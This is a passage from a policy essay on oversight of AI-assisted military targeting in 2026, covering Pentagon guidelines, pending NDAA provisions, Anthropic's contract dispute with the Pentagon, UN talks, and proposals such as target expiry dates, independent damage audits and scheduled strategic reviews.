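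The unpublished targeting manual of April 2026 suggests where policy may be heading. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that the manual envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The manual adds that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines.

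The Pentagon has also struggled to apply its existing guidelines. In October GAO reported on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some projects were at an early stage and ten is a small sample, so these results are better evidence of weak oversight than of how often the systems fail.

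### What Congress might change

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. Earlier acts require the Pentagon to report civilian casualties annually and to tell the defence committees when it changes the directive. The proposals for 2027 would go much further.

Section 1647 of the Senate bill covers autonomous weapons and other AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise, intervene in or stop a system's use of force. The Pentagon would have to test systems in realistic conditions, train staff to question and override them, and record failures. Section 1653 would require a clear human chain of command for every use of force. In the House bill, section 1524 would require the Pentagon to extend its directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force. This wording would clearly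 include Maven.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act is narrower. It would ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct some domestic surveillance, and it would ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without appropriate human judgement. The defense secretary could waive the last ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than trained people. The bill has not become law, but the Senate committee put its three bans into the authorization bill and dropped the waiver, according to Just Security. The bans would not cover most decision-support software.

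None of these provisions was law in early December. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats voting against it in protest at the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the other version a week earlier. Both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not pass a compromise, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader began preparing a larger package that might include a compromise (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Negotiators were still arguing over whether to cut off money for the war.

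### What witnesses said in September

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that holds hearings but cannot pass bills, heard five witnesses on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She wanted militaries to test their systems under realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt them.

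Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that policymakers should ask how a system fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is. A statistical system can give very different answers after a small change in its inputs, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct why.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI contributed to each incident. This modest change would force the military to record which strikes used AI. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and called for after-action reviews. He also warned against blaming AI for everything. If commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the software works within the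 limit they set.

The military has lost much of the staff who might do this work. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had also stopped funding a system for managing data on civilian harm, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run a centre for civilian protection.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven, tried to limit the model's use by contract. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. By October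 an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon argued that elected governments and their commanders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Both arguments have some force, because a company may know better than its customers how its product fails, and a military cannot easily plan around a supplier that might withdraw a tool in wartime. Trump's June memorandum addressed the military's concern by calling for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval.

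Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped officers from using Claude to help find or rank targets for people to approve, so Claude's role in Maven was largely outside the dispute over autonomous weapons.

### International talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Their expert group had a mandate to prepare elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. A new protocol would bind only the countries that ratified it. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons was in force in early December.

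Decision-support systems have received less attention. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution that encourages discussion of military AI more broadly. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says a binding framework is unlikely in the short term and argues that militaries should write their own rules, because hitting the wrong targets does not help them either.

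### Many rules for strikes, few for campaigns

Most of these rules would apply the same way no matter how many strikes a force had already carried out. Just Security notes that the bills before Congress do little about early target development, the pace and scale of operations, or reviews after a strike. A force could comply with nearly all of these rules and still bomb a long list of lawful targets to no purpose.

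| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover decision-support software? | Does it require a review of the list or the campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to take precautions | Binding | Yes, when people use it to plan attacks | Only indirectly |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, update overdue | Not clearly | No |
| Senate bill, section 1647 | Not passed | Yes | No |
| House bill, section 1524 | Passed by the House only | Yes | No |
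| AI Guardrails Act | Not passed | Mostly no | No |
| War Powers Resolution | In force since 1973 | Not relevant | Yes, of the campaign |

Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians during "military operations", a broader term than "attacks". Some lawyers read this as a duty to watch the effects of a whole campaign. A state that fights in self-defence must use no more force than its defence requires, and many lawyers apply that test throughout a war. This comes close to a legal duty of strategic review, but governments mostly judge their own compliance.

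The War Powers Resolution requires an American president to end hostilities after 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress authorises them. Presidents have often disputed the law or defined "hostilities" narrowly. The law also allows a great deal of bombing before the deadline. The strikes on Iran, for example, lasted 38 days before the April ceasefire.

### Five ways to require more review

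A target could expire after a set period unless somebody confirmed that it should stay on the list. At present it stays until somebody notices a reason to remove it. For example, if 2 per cent of the buildings on a list of 10,000 changed use each month, a 12-month expiry date would leave about 11 per cent of the entries wrong at any time, and a three-month one about 3 per cent. This assumes that analysts spread their checks evenly and catch every change. At 20 minutes a check, the 12-month expiry date would require about 280 hours of work a month, or roughly two analysts, and the three-month one about 1,100 hours, or seven or eight analysts.

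An expiry date on a target record would have to block a strike, because commanders overrode the warnings on old Iranian records. Renewing the record would also have to require new evidence. Staff reviewed the school in Minab several times without correcting its label, and a one-click renewal would be no better than those reviews.

With mandatory vetting, targets would be checked even if no one doubted them. The Joint Chiefs' objection that this would overload the intelligence agencies is reasonable for every truck and radar, but much weaker for fixed buildings in towns, which planners can vet before a war. Vetting would help most if the agencies had to use a source other than the record used to nominate the target. Otherwise, more people could approve a target and still repeat the Belgrade mistake.

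A limit on targets per reviewer would tie the pace of bombing to the number of available reviewers. If each reviewer had to spend ten minutes on a target, he could check 60 in a ten-hour shift, and a force that wanted 500 targets a day would need only nine reviewers at each stage. The limit is hard to choose. Ten minutes spent looking at a bad record achieves nothing, and no published experiment has established how many targets a trained officer can review before he starts missing errors.

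With independent damage assessment, commanders would know how often they hit the wrong thing. Auditors from outside the command that carried out the strikes could check a random sample. If they drew 400 of the 13,000 Iranian targets and found that 5 per cent were wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. If each case took one analyst two days, 40 analysts could finish in 20 working days. They would need access to classified files and to evidence from the ground, which is hard to get in enemy territory. But even a rough estimate from outsiders would be more credible than a low figure from the unit that dropped the bombs.

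A scheduled strategic review would examine whether the war is working, which none of these four measures does. Every 30 days, for example, it could require the commander to state the aim in writing, give evidence of progress other than the number of targets struck, and say what result would show that the strikes were failing. Planned strikes would stop unless the president renewed them, but forces could still defend themselves. The 1989 to 1991 nuclear review succeeded partly because senior officials with time and authority compared the targets with the guidance.

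Such reviews can also turn into a formality. Officials went through the names in the disposition matrix every three months and seldom objected. A president who has announced that he is winning may not want to hear otherwise, and no procedure can make him take the evidence seriously. A written record would at least show Congress what he knew when he decided to continue.

### The objection from speed

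Many officers think extra checks could lose a war against an equal opponent. Retired Air Vice-Marshal Mike Hart, a former British intelligence officer, makes this case in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (2025). He writes that NATO struggled to attack 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011, and that against a major power it would need to attack hundreds while the enemy jammed its communications and destroyed its headquarters. He wants AI to increase capacity more than tenfold without more staff, and wants commanders to delegate authority in advance so a ship or aircraft cut off from headquarters can keep fighting. Some targets, such as enemy artillery, would require a response faster than people can decide.

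Hart advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing of the kind he recommends, but others with different employers share his concern. Retired General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, doubts that procedures designed for fighting insurgents would suit a war with China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Votel recalls that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. The Pentagon's AI chief testified that Maven had already cut the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026).

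The objection is strong against a ten-minute minimum for every target. An artillery battery may fire and move within minutes, and the soldiers it is shelling could die if the response is slow. Any limit on reviewers would need an exception for such targets, with the rules settled beforehand.

The objection that review causes delay is much weaker against the other measures. Analysts can update and vet records of fixed targets in peacetime. Auditors work after the strike, and a monthly strategic review need not delay any launches. Accuracy also matters more when weapons are scarce. If a force fires 500 missiles a day and 10 per cent of its targets are wrong, it wastes 50 missiles daily that it may be unable to replace.

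Hart himself wants careful preparation and central control for strikes on some strategic targets, because hitting the wrong one could provoke a nuclear response. The controls he has in mind would tighten or loosen depending on the target and the stage of the war, and he compares them to a rheostat, which adjusts an electric current.

Under his plan, a unit that can fight for days without contact may keep firing after its government has decided to stop, and faster software cannot remove that risk. Commanders could reduce it by putting an expiry date on delegated authority, but a unit under attack when that authority expired would still have to be free to defend itself.
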